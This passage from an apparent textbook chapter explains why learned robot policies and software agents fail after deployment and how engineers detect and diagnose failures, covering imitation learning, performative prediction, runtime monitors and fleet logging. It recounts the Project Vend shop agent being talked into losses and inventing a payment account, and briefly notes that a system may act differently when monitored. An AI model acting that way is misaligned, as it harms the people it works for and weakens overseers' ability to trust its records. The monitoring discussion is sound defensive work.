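Partial recovery doesn't necessarily help much. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. For an error rate of ε = 0.01 and a sequence length of *T* = 100, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes. The number would be the same if the items were zeros and ones and each mistake flipped all the later answers until another mistake flipped them back.

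### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations. The learner then performs the task itself, and the expert records the right action for every state the learner reached. The developer adds these corrections to the earlier data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the process. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the learner's errors lead to.

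Under favourable conditions, the extra cost falls from order ε*T*² to order ε*T*. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert replaces the learner one step at a time, from the last step of the episode back to the first. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most *u* times the chance that the two disagree at that step. Over *T* steps, these changes add up to at most *uT*ε, with ε now measured on the states that the learner visits. For *u* = 1, ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the extra cost is at most 1. DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant to this bound.

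The main condition is that mistakes are recoverable. If a delivery robot drives off a pier, no expert can bring it back, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound returns to ε*T*². Some policy available to the learner must also do well on the combined states from all the rounds, though recovering from a skid may be harder to learn than driving straight. The number of rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to *uT*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, cautions that DAgger's bounds depend on such assumptions and do not guarantee performance with a finite amount of data.

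Ross and colleagues tested the method on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A simple controller adjusted the steering five times a second based on a shrunken image of the screen. When it trained only on laps driven by a person, more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, which added one lap of corrections per round, the controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. They also tested Super Mario Bros., where the controller trained by plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped early enough to avoid getting stuck, so its demonstrations did little to teach the controller how to get free.

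*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that human experts find it hard to give good corrections in DAgger because constant switching between the policy's actions and their own makes the machine oscillate. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

The experiments support the premise, since the recorded laps did not represent the inputs that the controller received. But a developer can use DAgger before deployment by letting a robot make its own mistakes in a laboratory, much as the Siemens team recorded recoveries from failed grasps.

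### When imitation avoids the quadratic cost

Later work has narrowed the conditions under which plain imitation fails. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that a behaviour-cloned learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert can grow at the slower rate that researchers had associated with interactive methods such as DAgger. The learner is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action. The main result assumes that the expert is deterministic (it always does the same thing in the same state), that the learner's family of policies includes the expert's, and that the learner uses one set of parameters for every step of the episode. The shortfall then grows at most in proportion to *T*. If the total reward for an episode has a fixed limit, as when the robot gets one point for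 finishing, the shortfall doesn't grow with *T*.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who took ε as given and asked how bad the result could be. Foster and colleagues ask how small the error becomes after training on *n* demonstrations. A longer demonstration contains more decisions to learn from, so the error per step shrinks as episodes get longer if every step uses the same parameters. They use the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, and prove that it is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the learner's. If this chance is 1%, the extra loss over 100 steps is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. An error of 1% per step would mean a 63% chance of at least one departure.

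In their experiments, a simulated walker and an Atari game player did not perform worse as episodes became longer. They also prove that no interactive method can do better in general without further assumptions about the policies. When experts act partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of *T*.

Robots may often fail to meet the condition that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A person who steers an arm by hand may see a cable that the robot's camera misses, so no function of the camera image can reproduce that person's actions. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners that cannot represent the expert's policy but can represent its value function, which is the reward to expect after each action if the expert carries on from there. They prove that such a learner can succeed if it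 can query the expert about states on its own path, and that demonstrations alone are not enough without stronger assumptions. In their simulations, their interactive method had the greatest advantage over behaviour cloning and DAgger when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

### Continuous actions

A learned policy playing a game with four buttons can press exactly the same ones as the expert, but a robot arm's commands consist of real numbers, so a learned policy will almost always be slightly off. The effect of these small deviations depends on whether the feedback loop shrinks or enlarges them. If an arm starts 1 mm off its path and each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, it is about 12 cm off after 50 steps. If each step multiplies the deviation by 0.9, the total never exceeds 1 cm, even if the arm makes a new 1 mm error at every step. Both arms would show the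 same 1 mm error when tested on recorded demonstrations.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even in machines that settle on their own after a push. In their construction, the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which of two machines it is controlling. The expert's corrections for one machine would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies them may make its errors grow. In one of their simulations, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

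The proof applies to policies that respond smoothly to the state and contain no randomness, or only randomness that is the same in every state. It describes a worst case, and the walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments, which also had continuous actions, did not have this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues show that some common techniques can avoid it, including action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before observing the state again, and using demonstrations that are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the machine is unstable by itself, as a balancing robot is, demonstrations of ordinary expert behaviour may not be enough, whatever the learning method.

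*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) provides guarantees for these exceptions. Action chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially if the machine is stable without the policy, which is often true of arms whose low-level controllers hold a commanded position. Otherwise, developers can add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the demonstrations include small deviations and the expert's corrections. In a simulated running task, enough noise did about as well as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly. Action chunking has a drawback around people, because a robot can't respond to a hand in its way until the chunk ends.

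Because errors compound in a closed loop, a fixed test set is a poor guide to how a robot will behave in one. But this is weak evidence that debugging has to wait for deployment, since a developer who owns the robot can run it in a closed loop, add noise and collect corrections before selling it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

People's reactions are harder to reproduce before deployment, because people get used to a system and change what they do. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as examples of a wider effect called performativity. A route planner that predicts an empty road and sends thousands of drivers down it makes its own prediction false. To engineers who see only the planner's data, this would look like an ordinary distribution shift.

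Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the machine-learning version to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, in which deploying a model is itself what shifts the data. Let θ be the model's parameters, *z* a piece of data, and ℓ(*z*; θ) the loss, or cost, of using the model on it. Ordinary training assumes that *z* comes from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction it comes from *D*(θ), the distribution that arises once people are reacting to the model. The performative risk is the expected loss on that distribution:

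PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a busy pavement, and θ is the number of seconds it allows for pedestrians. A robot that allows more time approaches more timidly, and people who notice its timidity step in front of it more often. Say the average delay is 4 + 0.5θ seconds. Before release, engineers record delays with θ set to zero, find an average of 4 seconds, and set θ to 4, which fits their test data perfectly. On the street, the average delay is 6 seconds. When they retrain the robot to allow 6 seconds, the delay rises to 7, and when they retrain it to allow 7, the delay rises to 7.5. With further retraining, both values approach 8 seconds, where the allowance equals the average delay.

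A model θ_PS is a performatively stable point if it minimises the expected loss on *D*(θ_PS), the data that result from deploying it. Stability guarantees only that retraining on those data returns the same model and that its predictions match outcomes on average.

The stable point may not be the best choice. Suppose the robot's loss is the square of the gap between its allowance and the delay, plus 4 for every second of delay. Ignoring random variation, the loss at the stable point is 0 + 4 × 8 = 32. If the engineers had left θ at 4, the delay would have stayed at 6 seconds, and the loss would have been 2² + 4 × 6 = 28, which is the lowest possible. Retraining does not find this setting because each round treats the pedestrians' behaviour as fixed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) states that, in general, the performative risk at the optimum is never higher than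 at a stable point. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable points can be far from optimal.

Retraining may also fail to settle on a stable value. If every second of allowance added 1.2 seconds of delay, successive rounds would give 4, 8.8 and 14.6 seconds, and keep growing. *D*(θ) also simplifies by assuming that people's behaviour depends only on the model now in use. Real pedestrians remember how the robot behaved last month, and children may invent a game of stopping it. The engineers can eventually stop adjusting this setting if such reactions die down, but if people keep finding new ones, the strong form of the claim, that debugging never ends, becomes more plausible.

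### An agent that ran a shop

Software agents have even more influence over their inputs, because they choose which pages to open, which tools to call and whom to write to. If a shopping agent is tested on a recorded session, the recording contains only the pages that someone else opened. When the agent clicks a different link, the page it needs next is missing.

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the experiment Project Vend and nicknamed the agent Claudius. Claudius looked for products on the web, ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

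The customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, soon learned that they could talk Claudius into discounts. It handed out discount codes, let people lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. After one employee requested such a cube, others began asking for metal objects, and the shop sold many of these for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned the point of a staff discount, since almost all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money. Claudius did refuse employees' orders for dangerous items. Some of its mistakes were unrelated to customer pressure, such as telling people to send payments to an account it had made up.

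In the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius access to customer records, item costs, and better web tools. It also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and appointed a second agent as chief executive to keep it disciplined. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the number of discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive was appointed. But the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and Anthropic credited the required checks more than the chief executive for the improvement. Employees still found new weaknesses. They interested both agents in a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids trading in onion futures.

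Anthropic changed several things at once, so we can't be confident which of them caused the improvement. Its employees are also unusual customers, who know how such models work and enjoy testing them. Even so, the discounts illustrate a general weakness of static tests. Suppose that 2% of customers ask for an unjustified discount and the agent grants half of these requests, so that it makes the mistake in 1% of sales. Other customers hear that asking works, and soon 40% of customers ask. The agent now makes the mistake in 20% of sales. In the earlier notation, *f*(*s*) is still one half, but *p*(*s*) has risen twentyfold. A static test is even less informative when people deliberately attack the system, because they can ignore every input that it handles well and keep varying the others until one succeeds.

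### Simulated customers and pedestrians

A developer might supply all these inputs before release by running the system in a closed-loop simulation with simulated people. Language models could play thousands of pushy customers overnight, and would very probably have exposed Claudius's tendency to give discounts too readily, since customers had to do little more than ask. Project Vend is therefore poor evidence that this defect could only have been found after deployment.

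But the simulated people have to react as real ones would. Andon Labs had built a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, before the office shop opened. Its customers' purchases roughly followed formulas based on price, season and weather, and the customers did not haggle over chat. A simulation like that can test whether an agent keeps its shelves stocked, but not whether it can refuse a discount when a colleague keeps asking for one.

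Even a simulator that includes the right kind of reaction may get its size wrong. If the engineers of the delivery robot assumed that each second of allowance adds 0.2 seconds of delay instead of 0.5, they would expect the delay to settle at 5 seconds, not 8. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that people's reactions depend on a model's predictions, not directly on its parameters. This is sensible for pedestrians, who see what the robot does but not θ. It also means the engineers might be able to reuse what they learned from an earlier robot that behaved similarly. For a robot that behaves in a new way, they would have to guess or measure the reaction.

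A small trial with real people, which is itself a small deployment, can partly measure how people's reactions change a robot's inputs. One robot on one street for two weeks may not change anybody's habits, but 500 robots over a year might.

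## Detecting failures during operation

Debugging a deployed system begins when a person or a program detects that it has failed. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system during an episode and raises an alarm when failure looks likely, ideally soon enough for a robot to stop or call for help. Fleet monitoring works over weeks instead of seconds, gathering records from every deployed copy of a system to look for patterns.

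A runtime monitor can catch a robot arm that shakes in front of a box because its plan keeps changing. It can't detect that new packaging has raised the share of dropped boxes from 1% to 1.5%, because each drop looks like any other. That increase will show up only in the fleet's records. Some defects are hard to find with either monitors or records. A household robot that switches off a stove while a resident is using it, as Gemma did in *HomeLoop*, may move smoothly and finish its own task on time, so the resident's complaint might be the first sign of trouble.

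### Signals during an episode

One possible signal of failure is an unfamiliar input. A neural network can turn each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. The monitor raises an alarm if the current embedding is far from those of the training images. This method requires no examples of failure, but it can raise false alarms, since a robot may well succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen.

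Engineers can also train an ensemble, which is a group of policies that learn from the same demonstrations but start from different random values. The policies should agree where the demonstrations were plentiful and consistent, and disagree where they were sparse. But they also disagree where several actions are equally good. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) found that ensemble-based monitors raised many false alarms when an arm was grasping or releasing something, because the original data allowed for more than one action at those moments.

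Another signal is inconsistency between successive plans. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out eight, and then plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may be about to hit it. But many policies pick their actions partly at random, so a single pair of plans can differ even when the policy's preferences haven't changed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Christopher Agia's Stanford dissertation, therefore describes a monitor called STAC that draws a whole batch of plans each time and compares the two distributions. If *D*ᵢ is the statistical distance between the overlapping parts of batches *i* and *i* + 1, the score after *j* comparisons is

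η = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ⱼ,

and the monitor raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold. Because the distances add up, slight jitter throughout an episode can trigger an alarm just as a few large changes can.

A robot can have consistent plans even when it has stalled or is putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Agia uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the episode as fine or failing. It needs the times because a slow robot looks much like a stuck one. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is fast enough to catch a stalled robot but too slow for one about to knock something over. The full system, Sentinel, runs STAC and the vision-language model side by side and stops the robot if either raises an alarm.

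### How much the monitors caught

Agia's tests used diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of episodes under familiar conditions and in 41% when the box had an unfamiliar size or shape. In a real task, a mobile robot had to push a chair into place, and the test had ten successful and ten failed episodes. For the box task, the results below combine familiar and unfamiliar conditions. A false alarm is an alarm in an episode that succeeded.

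| Signal | Box: failures caught | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures caught | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the policy's own outputs | 26% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar input, from the policy's own embedding | 94% | 30% | not tested | not tested |
| Inconsistent plans (STAC) | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Vision-language model, given video | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| STAC and the vision-language model together | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

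Under the changed conditions, all three monitors based on unfamiliar inputs raised an alarm in every successful episode. So did the vision-language model when it received one image instead of a video. In other simulated tests, which mostly produced failures of progress, STAC caught only 44% of the failures. Sentinel caught 93%, but its false-alarm rate was seven percentage points higher.

The chair results are encouraging but include only ten failures. Sentinel caught all ten, which is consistent with missing up to 26% of failures in the long run. It also raised one false alarm in ten successes, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate between under 1% and about 45%. Agia also notes that the system detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

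Liu and colleagues had tried predicting failures in 2023. Their monitor used a learned model of how each action would change the robot's situation to simulate 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It checked these for unfamiliar situations and for situations like those in which people had previously taken over from the robot. To reduce false alarms from failure predictions, it called for help only if at least five of the last ten states looked like failures.

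They tested it on a Franka arm, a common research robot, with two simulated tasks and two real ones. With human help, the arm packed coffee pods successfully in 92.5% of episodes by the third round of deployment, compared with 57.5% for an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger. For assembling gears, the figures were 82.9% and 70%. These are success rates for the robot and a person together, so they don't show what share of failures the monitor caught. A more direct measure is the number of moments when the monitor raised a flag and a person also intervened, divided by the number when either happened. This ratio ranged from 0.21 to 0.32. If the monitor and the person had each marked 100 moments, a ratio of 0.32 would mean that they agreed on about 48. Only one person took part in each task, and someone else might have intervened at different times.

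### Monitors for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, such as π0.5, is a policy that takes images and an instruction in words and outputs actions. It may receive an instruction that nobody has tried before, so engineers can't collect failures for every task in advance. *SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor that reads the numbers in such a policy's last internal layer. When a policy is failing, these numbers tend to be similar even if the tasks are different. A small network learns to recognise this similarity from episodes labelled as successes or failures.

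The simulated tests covered three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. They measured how often a method gave a failed episode a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. On average, two versions of the monitor did this 81% and 82% of the time on the tasks they had trained on, and 78% and 77% of the time on new tasks, where the best alternative reached 74%. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step. Comparing plans takes longer, since drawing ten plans instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

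In some of the real-robot examples in *SAFE*, the alarm came only after the object had slipped or the robot had frozen. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, suggest that alarms can come late because monitors trained on whole failed episodes learn what a robot looks like after a failure. They marked when each failure began in a set of 3,180 episodes and trained their monitor on the moments before it. On new tasks, the monitor scored up to 30% higher on their measure of early detection than the strongest learned alternative. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement, so that the robot could respond to each differently.

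*FailureSpot* (2026), another recent monitor, scores each moment of an episode separately to locate when a failure starts. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines how unlikely the policy's internal numbers are with how consistent its successive plans are, but it compares only plans that the policy has already produced. It trains without failed episodes.

### Choosing the threshold

All these monitors produce a score, and engineers have to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from successful episodes. Suppose engineers record 50 successful episodes and want at most 10% of future successful episodes to cause an alarm. They take the highest score from each episode, sort the 50 scores, and use the 46th smallest as the threshold.

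The next successful episode adds a 51st score. If that episode is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the order. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five places, which has a chance of 5/51, or 9.8%. Had the engineers taken the 45th smallest score, the chance would have been 6/51, or 11.8%, which is over their limit. In general, with *n* successful episodes and a limit of δ, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

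*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The method works for any distribution of scores, but guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate takes many successful episodes. Agia had ten for the chair task. With ten, even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1/11, or 9.1%.

The 9.8% is also an average over all the sets of 50 episodes the engineers might have recorded. Their 50 may have had unusually low scores. There is about a one in nine chance that the true false-alarm rate at their threshold is above 15%.

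Calibrating a monitor only on successful episodes doesn't measure how many failures it will catch, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also has no false alarms. To guarantee a detection rate, engineers also need failed episodes. Podolinsky and colleagues use both kinds to look for thresholds that, with high probability, keep false alarms below one limit and the share of failures caught in time above another. When their method certified a threshold, it met both targets in every run, while other monitors met both in 57% to 71% of runs.

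The argument about 51 places depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the episodes was equally likely. This assumption fails when the environment changes. Suppose a warehouse installs brighter lamps, and the glare raises the scores of all episodes so much that more than half of the successful ones exceed the old threshold. The monitor would then raise a false alarm in each of those episodes. A change could also lower the scores of failures. The monitor would then miss more of them, and nobody would see an unusual number of alarms.

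*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) tested the *SAFE* monitor on a real robot arm with added clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. It scored the monitor by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. A perfect monitor scores 1. Averaged over a range of alarm thresholds, *SAFE* scored 0.41 with π0 and 0.75 with π0-FAST. Predicting failure every time would have scored higher, at 0.73 and 0.77. That rule does well when more than half of the episodes fail, as they did here, but a monitor should still beat it because the rule cannot tell failures from successes.

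Rajaprakash and colleagues address this by adding clutter and rewording instructions, rerunning the policy, and including the resulting episodes when training and calibrating the monitor. This raised the scores to 0.54 and 0.81, but with π0 the monitor still did worse than always predicting failure. Engineers must also guess which changes will occur, as they do when deciding what to simulate. On new tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor met its false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for other monitors. An operator still could not treat such a target as a guarantee.

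### When failures are rare

Even a well-calibrated monitor can be wrong in nearly all of its alarms. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 fails, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successes. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 fail, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises an alarm in 4,995 of the 99,900 successes. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore

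90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

Monitors look more reliable than this in the experiments because the experiments include so many failures. For its real-robot tests, *SAFE* used 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. At that ratio, 95% of the same hypothetical monitor's alarms would be correct. If a monitor's error rates stay fixed, a smaller share of its alarms will be correct as engineers repair the robot and failures become rarer.

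For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To guarantee this rate by conformal calibration, engineers would need at least 1,109 successful episodes, all from the conditions where the robot will work. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a bound on the chance of failure given an alarm, the number an operator would most want to know.

Whether 1.8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot pauses for two seconds and plans again, 50 unnecessary pauses in 1,000 episodes hardly matter. If every alarm goes to a remote assistant, who may also give a wrong answer, the company pays for about 55 useless calls for each useful one, and the assistants may stop looking carefully. The same monitor is very helpful to engineers who review recordings afterwards, because they can find 90 of the 100 failures by watching about 5,000 episodes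 instead of 100,000.

### Is the monitor any safer than the policy?

Most runtime monitors are learned systems, so they will also receive inputs that nobody tested. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes and its monitor misses 10% of failures. If the misses are unrelated to what caused the failures, 1 episode in 10,000 fails without an alarm. But if glare causes the policy's failures and also impairs the monitor, the monitor might miss 60% of them, which raises the figure to 6 in 10,000. Monitors that read the policy's internal numbers are a particular concern, because an error in those numbers affects both the policy and the monitor.

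On the other hand, a monitor has an easier job than a policy because it only has to detect that something is wrong, not work out what the robot should do instead. STAC can detect that the plans for closing a box keep changing even if the box is unfamiliar. Its threshold in the box task came from familiar conditions alone, yet under changed conditions it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successes. Engineers can also add checks that involve no learning, such as a time limit or a scale that weighs the packed box. A scale isn't affected by glare, but it can't detect that the robot packed the wrong item if the weight is right.

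The objection is therefore right that monitors can't guarantee they will catch every failure, as the results under changed conditions confirm, but they can still catch many that would otherwise go unnoticed. To find out what their monitors miss, operators need independent records of how episodes turned out.

### Watching a whole fleet

A large fleet records far more video than anyone can watch. Operators can set triggers, such as a hard stop, a dropped object or an alarm from the runtime monitor, that cause a robot to save a detailed record of the preceding seconds. Triggers capture only the kinds of event that someone anticipated. To find others, engineers can review a random sample of episodes in which no trigger occurred. By the rule of three, they would have to review about 30,000 such episodes and find no failures to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 contain one.

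Engineers can detect smaller changes in a robot's failure rate when they count more attempts. If a robot normally drops 1% of boxes, they expect ten drops in a week of 1,000 boxes, but chance alone will produce 15 or more in about 8% of such weeks. In 10,000 boxes they expect 100 drops, and 150 would almost certainly mean that something had changed.

Engineers can use drift tests to detect changes in the inputs even when they don't know how the episodes turned out. For example, they might compare the brightness of this week's camera images with the brightness of images from a reference week. A permutation test pools the brightness values from both weeks and randomly splits them into two groups, thousands of times. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the real weeks do, the inputs have probably changed.

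With enough data, a drift test will also detect the many changes that are harmless. If engineers test 100 quantities every week and accept a 5% false-alarm rate for each, they can expect five false alarms a week even if nothing changes. A drift test on inputs also misses concept shift, such as the warehouse's decision to send dented boxes to a different belt. Engineers can discover that problem only by checking where the boxes should have gone.

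Operators often find out late, or never, what the correct answer was. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this among the main difficulties of monitoring. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers and is mostly about generative AI, but the problem applies to robots as well. A packing robot may put the wrong charger in a box, and the company finds out only when the customer complains two weeks later. At 2,000 boxes a day, the robot will have packed another 28,000 by then. If the customer doesn't complain, the company will count the order as a success.

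Human takeovers provide quicker evidence. Liu and colleagues treated the moments just before a takeover as examples of failure, so they could train a monitor without letting the robot complete its mistakes. But the number of takeovers depends on the people as well as the robot. If operators take over in 4% of episodes in March and 2% in June, the robot may have improved, or the operators may have come to trust it too much. Takeovers also provide no evidence when a robot works unsupervised, such as at night.

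Complaints can reveal failures that no sensor or operator noticed, like the one with the stove, but they are a poor way to measure how common a failure is. Participants in the workshops warned that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that unhappy people are the most likely to answer. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people won't report problems if reporting is too much work or if they don't know they can. Complaints might double because failures doubled or because the company made the complaint button easier to find.

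There is also little agreement on how large a change should prompt action. Workshop participants wanted thresholds for triggering a review or a correction, and one said it is often unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. A robot fleet's operator could settle some of this beforehand, for example by deciding that an engineer will examine the recordings if the drop rate exceeds 1.3% over 10,000 boxes.

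### Records of what software agents do

A software agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to search the web, send a message or make a payment. These calls are easier to record exactly than a robot's movements. A useful record includes the time, the agent's version, the tool, the details of the request, the result, and the person the agent acted for.

Simple rules can detect many of these failures automatically. In Project Vend, a program could have flagged Claudius's sales at a loss by comparing each price with the purchase cost, and its made-up payment account by comparing each account number with the shop's real one. A month of sales records would also have shown how often Claudius gave discounts, which can't be seen from a single sale.

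Rules are less useful for judging whether a discount was reasonable or whether an email disclosed something private. Operators can have a second language model review the record and flag doubtful actions for a person to examine. Rao and colleagues report that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of such systems, and that practitioners are unsure how to combine human review with review by a model. A reviewing model may also share the agent's weaknesses, as Claudius's lenient AI chief executive did.

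The base-rate problem also applies here, on a larger scale. If agents make a million tool calls a day and a reviewing model wrongly flags one in 1,000 acceptable calls, people must check about 1,000 false alarms every day. They could start with the flagged calls that involve payments or deletions, which are the hardest to undo, but they would then find other mistakes later.

Collecting a complete record is difficult too. One task may involve a browser, a payment service and several cloud computers, each with its own log. Rao and colleagues describe fragmented logging as a barrier and note that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of many agents at the same instant. An identifier attached to every action would help engineers connect the logs, but no standard for such identifiers is widely used. Detailed logs also threaten privacy, since the times and details of an agent's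 actions may reveal its user's identity even when the identifier does not.

Some researchers worry that a system may behave differently when it is being monitored, so a record that shows no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Having no record is worse, because an agent may act differently when given exactly the same task again, and engineers who rerun the task to reproduce a failure may never see it.

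## Finding the cause of a failure

After finding a failure, engineers look for a cause that they can change and that predicts when the failure will happen again. If a robot drops a heavy box, for example, knowing the weight may help them predict the next drop, but the warehouse can't stop handling heavy goods. They could change one of the policy's billions of parameters, but knowing that it is slightly too high doesn't tell them which boxes the robot will drop.

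A full explanation usually covers the situation that triggered the failure, the component that responded badly, and the gap in the training data or specification that left the component unprepared. In one experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Its training data contained twice as many demonstrations of sliding the bin as of picking it up and repositioning it first. Researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see and which made sliding unreliable. The robot slid the bin every time and always failed. The trigger was the shifted weight, the responsible component was the policy, and the gap was the shortage of pick-and-place demonstrations. An engineer who missed that gap might ask for better bins or train a larger policy on the same unbalanced data.

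### Recording and replaying

Engineers usually start by recording what happened. They then replay the recording and change one factor at a time to find the part of the system where a change makes the failure disappear.

For their hospital robots, Mitrevski and colleagues built a black box modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It is designed as a separate device with its own power supply, so that it doesn't interfere with the robot. The prototype was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a database on a memory card. A robot's parts communicate in different formats and at different rates, so each data source has a filter that drops insignificant changes, converts the rest to a common format and stores them with a time stamp. The robot copies its records to a central server when it returns to charge. The filters save space, but someone has to decide beforehand which changes are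 insignificant, and a slow drift made up of tiny changes could be lost.

The time stamps can matter as much as the measurements. *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that stops half a metre from its target. One possible cause is that its sensor sends data once a second while the robot travels at half a metre per second, so its map of obstacles is out of date by the time it arrives. An engineer who saw only the robot's positions might blame the route planner.

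For a learned policy, the record must also include the exact version of θ, the instruction, and any random numbers that the policy used. With these, an engineer can replay the recorded observations through the policy. Suppose a packing arm closed its gripper 2 cm to the left of a box. If the policy chooses the same bad grip point in the replay, the problem is in the policy or its camera input. She can remove glare from the recorded image, or correct the camera's alignment, and see whether the grip point moves. If the policy chooses a good grip point in the replay, she should check the control program, the timing and the motors instead.

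Replaying recorded inputs can test a repaired policy only up to and including the first changed action that would have altered later inputs. Suppose the arm reached left at step 12 and knocked over a cup at step 40. If the repaired policy reaches right at step 12, the recorded image for step 13 still shows the arm on the left. From then on, the policy is responding to the wrong scene, so the engineer can't tell whether the new path would have hit a jug.

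To go further, she has to set up the scene again or simulate it. If the failure happens only sometimes, she also needs enough clean runs to rule out luck. For an arm that knocked over the cup in 20% of runs, it takes 14 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of seeing no failures by luck below the usual 5% limit.

### Why blame can't always go to one part

Varying one factor at a time works well when each factor has a separate effect. Suppose a robot drops a box only when there is glare on the camera and shiny tape on the box. Removing either one prevents the failure, so each looks like the sole cause. If instead either one alone can cause the drop, and both are present, removing just one changes nothing, and an engineer who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither is a cause.

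Learned components make this worse because they adapt to the rest of the system during training. A vision model might overestimate the width of every box by 1 cm, and a grip policy trained on its output might learn to close the gripper 1 cm further. Testing the vision model alone would reveal its error, but if an engineer corrects it, the robot starts crushing boxes because the gripper still closes the extra 1 cm. Engineers call this entanglement, and Sculley and colleagues at Google (2015) described it as "changing anything changes everything". Even within one model, changing one input can alter how much weight retraining gives to all the others.

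The defect here is in the combination of the vision model and the grip policy. Each is acceptable when paired with a suitable counterpart, so it makes little sense to blame either one. An engineer can still ask which change would prevent the most failures for the least work. The answer might be to retrain both parts together, or to leave the vision model's error alone until another component needs accurate widths.

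### Tracing failures to demonstrations

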